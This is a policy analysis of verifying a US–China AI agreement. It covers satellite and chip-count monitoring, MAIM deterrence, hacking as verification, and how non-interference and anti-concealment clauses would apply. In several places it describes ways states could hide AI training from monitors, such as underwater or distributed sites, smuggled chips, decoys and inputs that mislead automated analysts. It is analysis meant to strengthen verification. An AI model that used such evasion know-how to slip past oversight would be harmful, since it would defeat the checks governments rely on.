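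Technical evidence does not settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about tolerable risk, and Daley points out that neither came from an instrument. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections. Verification also faced a real technical problem, because a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large enough underground cavity. Some opponents made the most of this by assuming the conditions that best suited a cheat and treating any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying.

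AI could speed up this cycle by making harmless data more revealing. Summary reports of chip use, collected over many months, might show the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Combined with power consumption, job advertisements and shipping records, they might show when a new model was due. A government deciding what to hand over must also consider what a rival's future systems could extract from the data the rival has stored. Daley therefore concludes that a technically better monitor can leave less room for agreement.

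Satellites are partly outside this cycle because they don't need China's permission to collect images. China could give the joint body less data, but if it had promised not to interfere with American satellites, it could not also blind them without breaking that promise. This would limit American doubts and leave critics less uncertainty to exploit. It may be the best argument for including a non-interference clause in an agreement that also has inspections. But the clause would also oblige China to leave the satellites alone as improving American software extracted more from their images, and Beijing could regret signing it.

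Daley still proposes ways to pursue verification. He suggests designs that let an inspector confirm compliance without learning much else, and early joint tests of what each method detects and leaks. The Group of Scientific Experts offers a precedent, having spent two decades developing methods that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty later adopted. Daley admits that two decades will not be available for AI. That is a serious problem for a treaty that regulates AI models. A promise about satellites needs less preparation, because both governments already know roughly what a satellite can see.

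### Protecting the watchers when threats don't hold

The remaining objection is to deterrence itself. Soon after Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM, three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, published a critique, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates its main points. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point to attack. The two governments would watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

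Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to RAND's criticism that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". They argue that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defense. That may be right, but two governments that each believe they are defending themselves can still start a war by mistake.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the reasoning about monitoring is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage will give states the leverage to demand inspections. But the threat is credible only if the threatening state can monitor a red line, and for AI it may not be able to do that without the inspections. A state could get around this by threatening something else, such as ordinary data centers, until its rival accepted inspections. MIRI says this appears to be unprecedented and notes that states have reason to resist blackmail.

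A non-interference promise would make the problem a little less circular, because each government's monitoring from outside would be protected before it threatened anyone. But that monitoring would not show whether a country had crossed the red line that Hendrycks suggests, which is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Hendrycks thinks such an effort would take months and that a rival could detect it, while MIRI replies that it might move too fast for anyone to respond. A country could also approach the red line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

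If deterrence is shaky, better monitoring could make war more likely. A government that spots a dangerous project early can call its rival, protect its own systems or wait. But if it thinks it can still stop the project this month but not next month, early warning gives it a reason to attack at once. Protecting monitoring satellites would then mostly speed up the decision to strike.

Supporters of MAIM can fairly answer that better monitoring should reduce attacks on harmless projects, and that the prospect of discovery deters dangerous ones. AI Frontiers, in its critique of MAIM's reliance on observation, warned that a government that cannot see what its rivals are doing will tend to assume the worst. But this answer holds only if sabotage can stop a project, which MIRI doubts. It notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent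 of the machines it could have reached. In the war games MIRI cites, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both carried on more slowly. If real governments behaved similarly, protected monitoring would help them find targets for a long campaign of sabotage without restraining anyone.

Critics of MAIM disagree about what should replace it, and their proposals treat monitoring differently. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation for sabotage, hardens its AI sites and deliberately makes its progress difficult for China to judge. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. The strategy would include the kind of concealment that the ABM Treaty banned. MIRI would instead move the red lines earlier, to chip factories and concentrations of computing power, which a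 rival can observe. States could then monitor one another with their own satellites, but they would have to forgo or delay much of what advanced AI could offer.

Mazarr wants the two governments to pledge not to attack each other's AI projects while learning as much as possible about them. Non-interference would suit this plan better than it suits MAIM, because Beijing has less to fear from an observer that has promised not to strike, if it believes the promise. But Mazarr also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of America's AI infrastructure to protect it from attack. If China did the same, the United States would find it much harder to gather the intelligence Mazarr calls for.

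A country may be able to protect its AI sector without hiding it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose to deter conflict by making the sector resilient enough to survive an attack. If a country spread its computing power over many sites with spare capacity, a rival that knew every location would gain little by striking a few. In the invented example, more access would then do less to make an attack attractive, and the two governments could again find a level of monitoring that suited both. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers to stay vulnerable because their strategy depends on the threat of sabotage, but that vulnerability also gives a government its best reason to blind the satellites overhead.

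## How much of a rival's AI program can be seen from outside

The value of a promise not to interfere with monitoring satellites depends on what the satellites can detect. Intelligence agencies do not publish what they can detect, so most of the evidence comes from researchers working with commercial satellite images, company records and court cases. Agencies can probably detect at least as much as these researchers, because they can use the same material and add their own.

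Later work adds signals and cyber collection to Wasil and colleagues' 2024 list of methods, and some of it quantifies where a method fails. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, governments could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. But one scheme in the report needs special hardware inside the data centers and a shared site that both sides trust, which a government working from outside does not have.

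### Cooling towers and power lines

Researchers measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, a unit named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Each H100 draws about a kilowatt, including its share of the server's power. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Not far below that size, the cooling equipment is no longer distinctive.

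| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Ground-mounted cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very few buildings of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a pad or roof | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial building; it fits in a 12-meter container |

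The 10,000-chip site stands out because it needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor, and few buildings that small have a cooling tower. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3 percent of smaller buildings.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin and comes mainly from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built to spot data centers in satellite images. The classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

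Images also give a rough idea of a site's size. The research institute Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number and diameter of the fans on its cooling units, and checks permits and company disclosures (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). It warns that true cooling capacity may be twice the estimate or half of it (quoted in 404 Media, *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*). A site estimated at 100 megawatts could therefore hold from 50,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also expects to miss some obscure sites. Public listings of data centers have gaps too, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends images as an independent check on them.

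Electricity records can reveal more than a photograph, because a data center draws nearly the same power day and night while most businesses do not. But cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges also have flat loads. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. Chinese utilities will not hand their records to an American agency, so the agency would have to steal them. Aircraft and drones see a site in finer detail than satellites, but a state can close its airspace to them.

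A government could also try to hide a site from satellites and infrared cameras by putting it underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that heat would reveal an underwater data center only in very shallow or calm water. The main obstacle is maintenance, since large training runs still need technicians to handle the machines, which is extremely difficult on the seabed. Such a site would make economic sense only if its owner cared more about secrecy than about cost or speed. It would be easiest to detect during construction, because few firms make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions.

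### How much a small site can do

Whether a 10-megawatt limit is good enough depends on what the watching state fears. An H100 performs at most about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so a hidden site with 10,000 of them would pass the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10<sup>24</sup> operations, in about 28 hours at full speed. At a third of full speed, which is closer to what real training achieves, it would take under four days. The 16 chips that the draft lets anyone keep undeclared would need two years at full speed.

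Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a looser ban, at 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The 10,000-chip site would need more than three years at full speed to reach that threshold, and satellites would have a fair chance of catching anyone who used a bigger site to get there sooner. So unilateral imagery could support a limit on the largest projects, but a limit as strict as MIRI's would need inspectors or some other access.

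The useful limit is also likely to fall. Better algorithms reduce the computation that a dangerous model needs, and better chips fit the same computation into a smaller building.

### Counting chips

A state can also track AI chips instead of searching for data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends this as the more reliable approach, because secret data centers may be hard to find while very few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory used with them.

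Counting chips gives a rough upper limit on how many anyone could be hiding. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If one government had all of these in one place, the site would draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large power station produces, and satellites would find it easily. The estimate of a million matters as an upper limit on the total number of chips spread across many smaller sites.

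The count is much less certain for China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The low end is close to what indictments and press investigations point to directly. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power, implying a total of roughly 2 million H100-equivalents. An earlier estimate by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put smuggled chips at between 1 and 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 percent.

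ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports a higher total of about 2.8 million, which two of the newsletter's writers reached separately. One added up every way China could have acquired chips, and the other worked backward from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. They did not share numbers until both had finished. The second writer admits that they could both be wrong in ways that cancel out. Some of the gap between 2 million and 2.8 million may come from different dates or ways of counting, but a gap of 800,000 is as large as eight hidden sites of 100,000 chips each.

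Customs and financial records miss much because smugglers expect the checks. In testimony to a US House committee, the technology analyst Gregory Allen cited smugglers who learned of an inspection in advance and relabelled other machines with the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China. American officials have tried to counter such tricks by hiding location trackers in some shipments, but only those already under suspicion, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*.

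Published documents can also reveal parts of a rival's AI program. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of procurement notices from the Chinese military, which show it buying American chips and AI models trained on those chips. The notices are good evidence of who is buying, but they reveal little about secret projects, and Beijing could stop publishing them.

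### How large a hidden project could be

Even together, these methods could miss a fairly large site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They call the effect of deliberate concealment under-investigated, so the range is an informed judgment.

The forecasting group AI Futures Project published a more detailed estimate in July 2026 as part of *Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI together. *Plan A* assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both countries carry out their plans competently. Under those assumptions, China could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5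 million H100-equivalents, not accounting for the chance that the United States finds the project later. That is 7 percent of the chips Koopmanschap and Barten count today, but the scenario is set in the late 2020s, when the world has many more.

AI Futures Project thinks a hidden share this small would take a long time to become dangerous. Its best guess is that ten times less computing power makes the acceleration of AI research about six times slower, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, progress would be 36 times slower, and four months of work would take twelve years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author helped write the scenario, reports the group's estimate as more than a decade. At the low end of the range, however, the same work would take only about four years.

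These numbers are too optimistic for a world without an agreement. In the scenario, the two governments share control of the chip supply, read the manufacturers' customer records and audit each other's data centers. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the United States would have to find Chinese sites with satellites, spies and any information the chip companies provide.

Satellites are more useful for early warning. A satellite that passes every few days has dozens of chances to photograph a data center's foundations, power lines and cooling equipment during construction, even if the work takes only four months. A project that moves chips into an existing building gives much less warning.

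### Many small sites in place of one big one

A government that wanted to avoid building anything visible could spread a training run over many small sites linked by the internet. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) describes work by Google DeepMind that cut the data traffic between such sites by a factor of about 100. But the largest successful decentralized run has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

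MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a gap in MIRI's own draft treaty. A cheat could collect thousands of chips in groups just small enough to escape registration, then train one model on all of them. After simulating such networks, MIRI added a limit on each group's memory. The limit would nearly double the cheat's costs and force it to use five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit every site, and MIRI thinks it highly unlikely that nobody would reveal the operation.

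The argument is convincing for a country that has signed the treaty, because whistleblowers would have legal protection and inspectors could follow up on a single suspicious site. Without a treaty, an odd rack of servers in an office basement would probably be legal, and a Chinese technician who visited it would have no reason to think otherwise. Scher and Thiergart suggest a more realistic version, in which several ordinary data centers with perhaps 5,000 chips each work together on one large run. Satellites might find every building without revealing that they were part of the same project.

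### Intercepts, hackers and insiders

The simplest way to learn how good a rival's model is would be to use it, and American analysts can do this with many Chinese models because the companies release them openly. They can't do it with a model the developer keeps to itself. Lohn (2026) gave the example of Anthropic's Mythos in testimony to a US commission on relations with China. Outsiders could not test Mythos at the time, so China would have had to steal the model to learn what it could do.

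Any promise to protect monitoring faces a serious difficulty, because a spy who copies a model to measure it has also stolen it. Hendrycks and colleagues class that theft as sabotage on their escalation ladder, so the surest way to find out whether a rival's AI is dangerous would count as an attack.

Spies have many ways to get access to a rival's AI program. Lawfare points out that many companies rent space in shared data centers, where an American developer could be training its best model inches from a Chinese tenant's servers. Intercepted communications can also reveal plans, budgets and test results, even if no one steals a model. But a careful project could keep its most sensitive discussions off networks, and foreign analysts would then have to rely on human sources.

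People have often mattered more than machines in verification. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that agencies could watch a rival's AI researchers for sudden changes in behavior that might mean they had joined a secret project. The nuclear record supports relying on national agencies, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from governments' intelligence services rather than from its own work, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). States with weak services could rely on what stronger ones share. MIRI's treaty would partly reverse this, with the coalition's technical body passing all its information to Washington and Beijing for their own assessments.

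In the AI Frontiers critique of MAIM, Arnold judges that American labs have been lax about security, while Chinese firms are harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to the state and Beijing faces fewer legal limits on watching its own people. A non-interference promise that covered only satellites would not reduce China's advantage in access to insiders.

### Twelve suspects, two culprits

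AI already searches images and writes reports for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In *Emergent Intelligence*, an article from the CIA, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen place more hope in using AI to combine large and varied sets of data, though they acknowledge that it still has limits. For data centers, this could mean matching a building permit, a chip shipment and a power line that a person would never have read about together.

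Private companies can do this too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Chinese firms, some with links to the Chinese military, were selling information drawn from open sources with the help of AI on American bases and the movements of American aircraft carriers during the war with Iran. A data center is easier to monitor than a carrier because it stays in one place. A treaty promise between two governments would not obviously cover a company that sells such analysis.

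More analysis also produces more mistakes, because dangerous sites are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has 200 large AI sites and two of them are illicit. American analysts flag an illicit site 90 percent of the time and an innocent one 5 percent of the time. On average they flag 1.8 of the illicit sites and 9.9 of the 198 innocent ones, or about 12 in all. Only about 15 percent of the flagged sites are illicit, and there is still about a one in five chance that the analysts missed at least one of the two.

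Even if the analysts caught every illicit site, the share of flagged sites that were illicit would rise only to 17 percent. Cutting false alarms from 5 percent to 1 percent instead would raise it to nearly half. A second check on the flagged sites, with the original error rates but different evidence, would raise it to about three quarters, but the analysts would miss more illicit sites. The second check has to be independent, because another AI system that looks at the same picture of the same cooling towers will tend to make the same mistake.

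AI makes it tempting to watch smaller sites as well. If the analysts screened 10,000 smaller sites with the same 5 percent error rate, they would flag about 500 innocent ones. Automated screening can therefore help analysts decide where to look next, but it is a poor basis for accusing anyone. The false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 shows how quickly a military can start acting on an AI system's mistake.

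AI may also make some of the evidence less reliable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will make technical collection cheap and accessible but flood analysts with noise and disinformation, and concludes that human spies will matter more. If that is right, satellites will still find buildings well, but governments will rely even more on informants to learn what happens inside them.

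### When size says less about progress

Most of these methods estimate how much computing power a rival has, but a government wants to know how capable the rival's AI is. Computing power and capability used to go together fairly closely. Arnold argues that new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter just as much as chips. These advances also spread. AI Futures Project assumes that a covert project would pick up algorithms developed elsewhere, though it could not do the same with chips.

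IFP's *The H20 Problem* explains that inference, which means running a finished model, has become central to improving models. Developers have a model attempt many problems and then train it on the successful attempts, and most of that work is inference. The H20, a chip that Nvidia sold legally to China, was 20 percent faster at inference than the H100, which American rules banned from sale there. A data center that seems to be answering customers' questions may therefore be making the next model. This makes it harder for states to distinguish destabilizing projects from consumer services, as Hendrycks and colleagues want them to do.

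AI systems that do AI research would weaken the link further. They run on the same chips as chatbots, so a company could move half its chips from customers to research agents without changing its power use, and photographs from before and after would look the same. IFP thinks that even a deliberately slowed form of automated research might improve AI much faster than it improves today. In that case, an estimate of a rival's progress could be badly out of date within a few months, even if analysts had counted every chip correctly.

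A government can still learn something from a rival's computing power. If having a tenth of the computing power makes progress six times slower, a country with a tenth of its rival's chips is unlikely to catch up in secret by cleverness alone. AI Futures Project says most of its uncertainty about the sixfold figure comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now, which is what outsiders are worst placed to measure.

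### Arnold's critique and the reply

Poor proxies are one of four observability problems that Arnold finds in MAIM. A second is speed, because the threat of sabotage can deter a project only if rivals would notice its progress in time, and a breakthrough might take weeks or less. A government that suspects a breakthrough is close must either wait for better evidence or attack at once, and it knows that its rival faces the same choice. A third problem is that development is spread over many labs and sites. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted verification to handle this in the far future, but Arnold objects that the tools may arrive only after AI has passed the dangerous thresholds.

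Finally, espionage can itself cause a crisis. Access that lets a spy judge a rival's progress also lets the spy steal the rival's work, and the victim may not believe that the intruder only wanted to look. Arnold doubts that the Cold War's tacit tolerance of spying would survive when each side thinks that losing the race means lasting subordination.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence has these problems, and that governments would be just as ignorant of each other's progress, and just as frightened, if nobody had proposed MAIM. They are right about the ignorance, but a doctrine of sabotage changes what a government does with a wrong guess. In the invented example, ten of the twelve flagged sites are innocent. A government that is only racing might waste money on them, while one that has promised to sabotage dangerous projects would be under pressure to act before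 it knew which sites were innocent.

The reply is stronger if, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, frightened states would sabotage each other with or without a doctrine. The only choice would then be between attacking with poor information and attacking with better information, so protecting the satellites would help either way. Satellites can show fairly reliably that a rival has not built another huge site, which should prevent some false alarms. But they are much less able to confirm that a particular site is dangerous, and a government would need that confirmation before it attacked.

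## What would count as interference with AI-enabled intelligence

If the United States and China copied the 1972 non-interference clause into an agreement on AI, it would plainly bar China from blinding an American satellite that was checking Chinese compliance. It is less clear whether the clause would bar China from altering the satellite's pictures on an American server, or from misleading the software that searches them for data centers. The clause may not protect American hacking of a Chinese laboratory, which might produce the most useful intelligence.

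Allan Krass's 1985 book for SIPRI divided monitoring into parts, including an instrument such as a satellite camera and a means of processing the data. It listed artificial intelligence among the techniques that might still be far from their potential. In AI-enabled intelligence, a rival could interfere with the sensor, with the data in transit or in storage, or with the AI system that interprets the data. The ABM Treaty's wording fits satellites easily but fits data and software less well, and it fits worst when the sensor is software hidden in someone else's phone.

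### Hacking as a means of verification

Satellites rarely show what a data center is for, so monitoring would probably come to rely on hacking. MIRI's draft treaty counts "cyber" capabilities as NTM, but, like the ABM Treaty, it protects NTM only if a state uses them consistently with "generally recognized principles of international law". Whether it would protect hacking depends on how that phrase is interpreted.

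No treaty bans espionage in peacetime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which a group of international lawyers set out how existing law applies to cyber operations, concludes that cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law but that "the method by which it is carried out might do so". CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a guide from a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia, reports that most of the lawyers thought an unlawful intrusion stays unlawful when its purpose is spying, while a minority thought spying excuses some intrusions that would otherwise be illegal.

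The US government takes a permissive view. In 2020 Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, argued that international law does not prohibit espionage as such, even when it involves some intrusion into foreign territory, because states practice it and no treaty forbids it. In 2021 the US government added that remote operations on another country's computers could be illegal in some cases but are not automatically so, most clearly when they have little or no effect there. According to ComplexDiscovery's *University of Exeter and CCDCOE Publish Cyber Law Handbook Guiding Nation States*, governments agree that international law governs what states do in cyberspace but still dispute how sovereignty and non-intervention apply.

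Common practice does not make a method lawful. International law protects embassy documents, yet states often hack embassies. According to CCDCOE's *Scenario 02*, the protection survives because the victims regularly condemn the hacking and the states responsible offer no legal justification.

Most of the targets in AI would be private companies, so spying on them raises the issue of trade secret theft. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own firms. This was a political promise, and according to CCDCOE the prevailing opinion is that customary law contains no such ban. Whether spying breaks the promise depends on its purpose, and with AI the purposes are hard to separate. An American agency that copied a Chinese developer's training code to judge whether it was dangerous would also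 hold code that American developers could use.

An American lawyer could still argue that espionage is consistent with the principles of international law because it breaks none of them. A Chinese lawyer could reply that "generally recognized" covers only methods that states openly accept. The history favors the narrower reading. In *Technology and politics*, a chapter of SIPRI's 1985 book, Krass wrote that states did not generally recognize the interception of electronic communications as legitimate NTM. Missile test data was the one narrow exception. The Soviet Union did not even accept American listening stations in third countries.

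In 1996 the negotiators of the nuclear test ban also disagreed over the term "national technical means" (NTM). The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group that followed the talks, found that some delegations meant satellites and seismic stations, while others included intercepted communications. The broadest definition also covered whistleblowers, leaks and spies. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude NTM altogether, partly because only a few states had them and partly because accepting them might legitimize espionage. The United States called the issue a "treaty breaker", since the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had hinted that they would not certify to the Senate that a treaty without NTM was verifiable. The chair's compromise allowed NTM consistent with generally recognized principles of international law, which the Russians understood to exclude espionage. China accepted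 the text after the chair stressed that it respected the sovereignty of states.

So if Washington offered Beijing the 1972 wording today, Beijing could reasonably say that it had never understood those words to cover hacking. Even some American usage supports this reading. The Federation of American Scientists noticed in 2019 that the US Army had renamed its national technical means and defined them as space-based sensors. China's own hackers have become far more capable since 1996, which may have softened its objections in private, but China would gain little by saying so in a treaty.

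### Why a state can expel a spy

Even if hacking were clearly lawful under international law, a promise not to interfere with it would make little sense, because a Chinese company that found American spyware on its network would have to leave it running. Espionage has never had such a rule. A state may send spies without breaking international law, but the state that catches them may still imprison them, because its own law usually forbids what they did. CCDCOE notes that domestic law usually prohibits this kind of hacking too.

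The company also can't tell whether an intruder is there to spy or to sabotage, because both start with the same break-in. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are hard to predict even without faults, which can hide attacks that quietly degrade them. A company that let a known intruder stay could never be sure that a disappointing model wasn't the result of sabotage. Article XII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes the problem worse by letting governments use cyber operations, as a last resort, to sabotage a project that breaks the agreement. American code placed on a Chinese network to verify compliance under another article could also be preparation for such an attack.

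To claim protection for an intrusion, Washington would have to acknowledge it as American. Beijing would then know where to look and could move anything sensitive elsewhere. Companies also expel many spies without noticing. A routine software update may close the flaw that let an agency read an engineer's messages, and if that counted as interference, any company that kept its software updated would be breaking the treaty.

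None of this applies to a satellite. It stays in space, which no state owns, and a camera in orbit only receives light and heat that have already left the site. Krass records one American interpretation that treated all "passive sensors" in space as legitimate, like satellite photography. China can leave such a satellite alone without changing anything on its own territory, and the satellite can't damage what it photographs. Even without a non-interference clause, it has some protection, because the Outer Space Treaty requires states to act with "due regard" for one another's interests. Gleason and Riesbeck report that many scholars think deliberate interference with a satellite would breach this duty.

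In most cases, then, the useful test is whose equipment a state has acted on. The non-interference clause limits what a state does to the other side's equipment, and the concealment ban limits what it does at home. American spyware on a Chinese machine is harder to classify because it is one side's code running on the other side's equipment. But the machine's owner has to be able to decide what runs on it, so removing the spyware is not interference.

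The two governments could still agree not to treat hacking for espionage as the start of an attack when they discover it, and not to damage the networks they hack into. The Berlin research group interface describes spying for national security as something states accept implicitly and grudgingly. A treaty that tried to turn this acceptance into a right would probably weaken that acceptance.

### Security that also hides

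The ABM Treaty's ban on "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification raises a different problem, because read literally it might cover a laboratory's security measures. A laboratory that encrypts its traffic and limits access to its model weights protects them from thieves, but it also prevents a rival government from learning what it has built. Encryption is deliberate, and it impedes verification more effectively than physical cover does. Krass observed that camouflage against satellites was elaborate and often unreliable, whereas a properly encrypted signal would defeat the most powerful computers.

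In a table of the tasks ahead, Hendrycks and colleagues list both patching known vulnerabilities in AI developers' systems and surveilling rival AI projects. The surveillance can rely on the same vulnerabilities that need patching. Apple sends each iPhone security fix to customers everywhere, so a fix that protects an American laboratory may also stop an American agency from spying on a Chinese one. A laboratory could choose moderate security that only the best intelligence agencies would get through, but it has most reason to fear theft by those same agencies.

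If a concealment ban applied to laboratory security, governments would have to choose between monitoring each other and protecting dangerous models from theft. Most would choose security, and they would be right to, because a stolen model can't be recalled.

An exemption for normal practice might separate ordinary security from interference. The ABM Treaty exempted practices that were current in 1972, but a fixed date would work badly for AI. Security at many laboratories is still weak, and an exemption tied to the day of signing would protect only those weak measures. The standard would have to change over time. It could exempt any measure that owners of comparable facilities use for reasons unrelated to the agreement. AI developers could then encrypt their traffic, as banks do, and control who enters their buildings, as cloud companies do. A roof over the cooling units would be exempt if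 the owner built such roofs at all its sites, but would look suspicious if only one site had them.

Another model is the nuclear test ban, which gives states the right to protect sensitive installations. Paragraph 7 of its *Article IV* extends that right to confidential information "not related to the Treaty". That works for nuclear tests because most military secrets have nothing to do with whether a bomb went off underground. It would work less well for AI. A developer's customer records would clearly be unrelated to a limit on training, but its training code would be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of compliance.

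A physical boundary would be easier to apply. States could agree not to disguise what a site shows to the outside, such as its buildings, power lines and waste heat, while leaving each other free to secure whatever is inside the computers. Inspectors and officials could check most of that from a photograph. But a rival would still need declarations or inspections to learn what the site was for. Article V of MIRI's draft contains a partial version of this rule, forbidding governments to conceal or scatter chips to avoid registering them. It covers the chips themselves, so it applies whether or not anyone is monitoring by satellite.

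### Pictures in transit and in storage

A rival could leave a satellite's camera alone and attack the link that carries its pictures to the ground. The ABM Treaty does not mention links, but there is a good case for including them. Gleason and Riesbeck argue that even commercial communications satellites might count as NTM under the test ban, because they carry data from the treaty's monitoring stations to its data center in Vienna. By the same reasoning, a relay satellite or ground station that carries pictures of data centers would be part of the means of verification. The American analysis of the test ban says that a party may not "destroy, blind, jam, or otherwise interfere with" another's NTM, and jamming affects a radio link as easily as a sensor.

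An agreement would need to address ground stations in third countries explicitly, given the Soviet attitude to them. It would also need to address companies, because governments buy many images from commercial operators. A private satellite is not obviously a *national* technical means, although the communications example suggests that ownership need not matter.

Stored data is less straightforward. If Chinese hackers broke into an American archive and altered pictures of a Chinese site, the satellite would still work, but American analysts would reach the wrong answer. This seems to be interference on any sensible reading, since the purpose of the non-interference clause is to let each side check the other. If the hackers only copied the pictures, it would be ordinary espionage, because the Americans could still check everything they could check before.

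### Misleading the analyst

The AI system that interprets the data is the part least like anything the negotiators had in mind in 1972. A rival could cause it to produce false conclusions by tampering with its software or training data, or by arranging the scene that the sensors record.

Tampering from the inside, like altering stored pictures, is an act on the monitoring state's own equipment. The old clause arguably covers it because the clause protects means of "verification", and raw pictures can't be used to verify anything until someone has interpreted them. But a government could read "technical means" as meaning collection only, and Krass warned that a method falls outside the protection if one party does not recognize it as legitimate NTM. Drafters could avoid the argument by adding a few words that extend protection to the systems that process what NTM collect, without describing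 those systems. Gleason and Riesbeck give several reasons for leaving NTM undefined, including that it protects sources and methods and that uncertainty helps deter cheats. A general phrase would preserve both benefits.

Armies have long used decoys, and a decoy on Chinese soil does not touch any American system, so the relevant rule is the ban on concealment. Strictly speaking, though, a decoy adds something to the scene instead of hiding something. SALT II's broader language, about measures that hinder or impede verification, would cover decoys more clearly than the 1972 wording, and a new agreement should mention deception explicitly.

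AI makes intent easier to judge. A net over a silo may keep off snow, and a government can always claim that it does. But something that misleads software and that a person would ignore in the same picture has almost no innocent use, so it is fairly good evidence of intent, though it is difficult to find.

A non-interference clause should not cover everything that might mislead an AI system. Much open-source intelligence comes from job advertisements, company announcements and official statistics, any of which may be false. Governments often lie in public, and a promise not to would be unenforceable. A false entry in a declaration required by a treaty already breaches the duty to declare, which is simpler to prove than interference.

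The AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine would need their own rule, because the sensor, data and analyst would all be inside a rival's facility. An inspector would examine code and commands there and report little more than whether the site was creating a new destabilizing model. If the two governments had agreed to install it, tampering with it would be interference even though it was on the rival's territory.

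### Six cases

The table applies these distinctions to an agreement that includes the non-interference clause and a ban on deliberate concealment and deception, with an exemption for normal practice.

| Case | Judgment | Reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A roof over a cooling plant | Ordinary practice, usually | Owners cover equipment against noise and weather | It appears at one site only, or just after a rival asked about that site |
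| Encrypted traffic | Ordinary security | Developers need it against thieves, and other industries use it | The developer had to share those records under the agreement |
| Decoy heat sources | Concealment | They give a false picture of where chips are running | They protect a military site the agreement does not cover |
| A jammed radar satellite | Interference | The jammer acts on the other side's sensor | The jamming was accidental, or the satellite was not checking compliance |
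| Inputs meant to mislead an automated analyst | Concealment if they are part of the scene; interference if someone plants them in the analyst's own system | The first alters what there is to see, the second alters the watcher's equipment | The software made an ordinary mistake |
| An expelled intruder | Ordinary security | The intruder was using the victim's computers | Very little, unless the host had agreed to the access |

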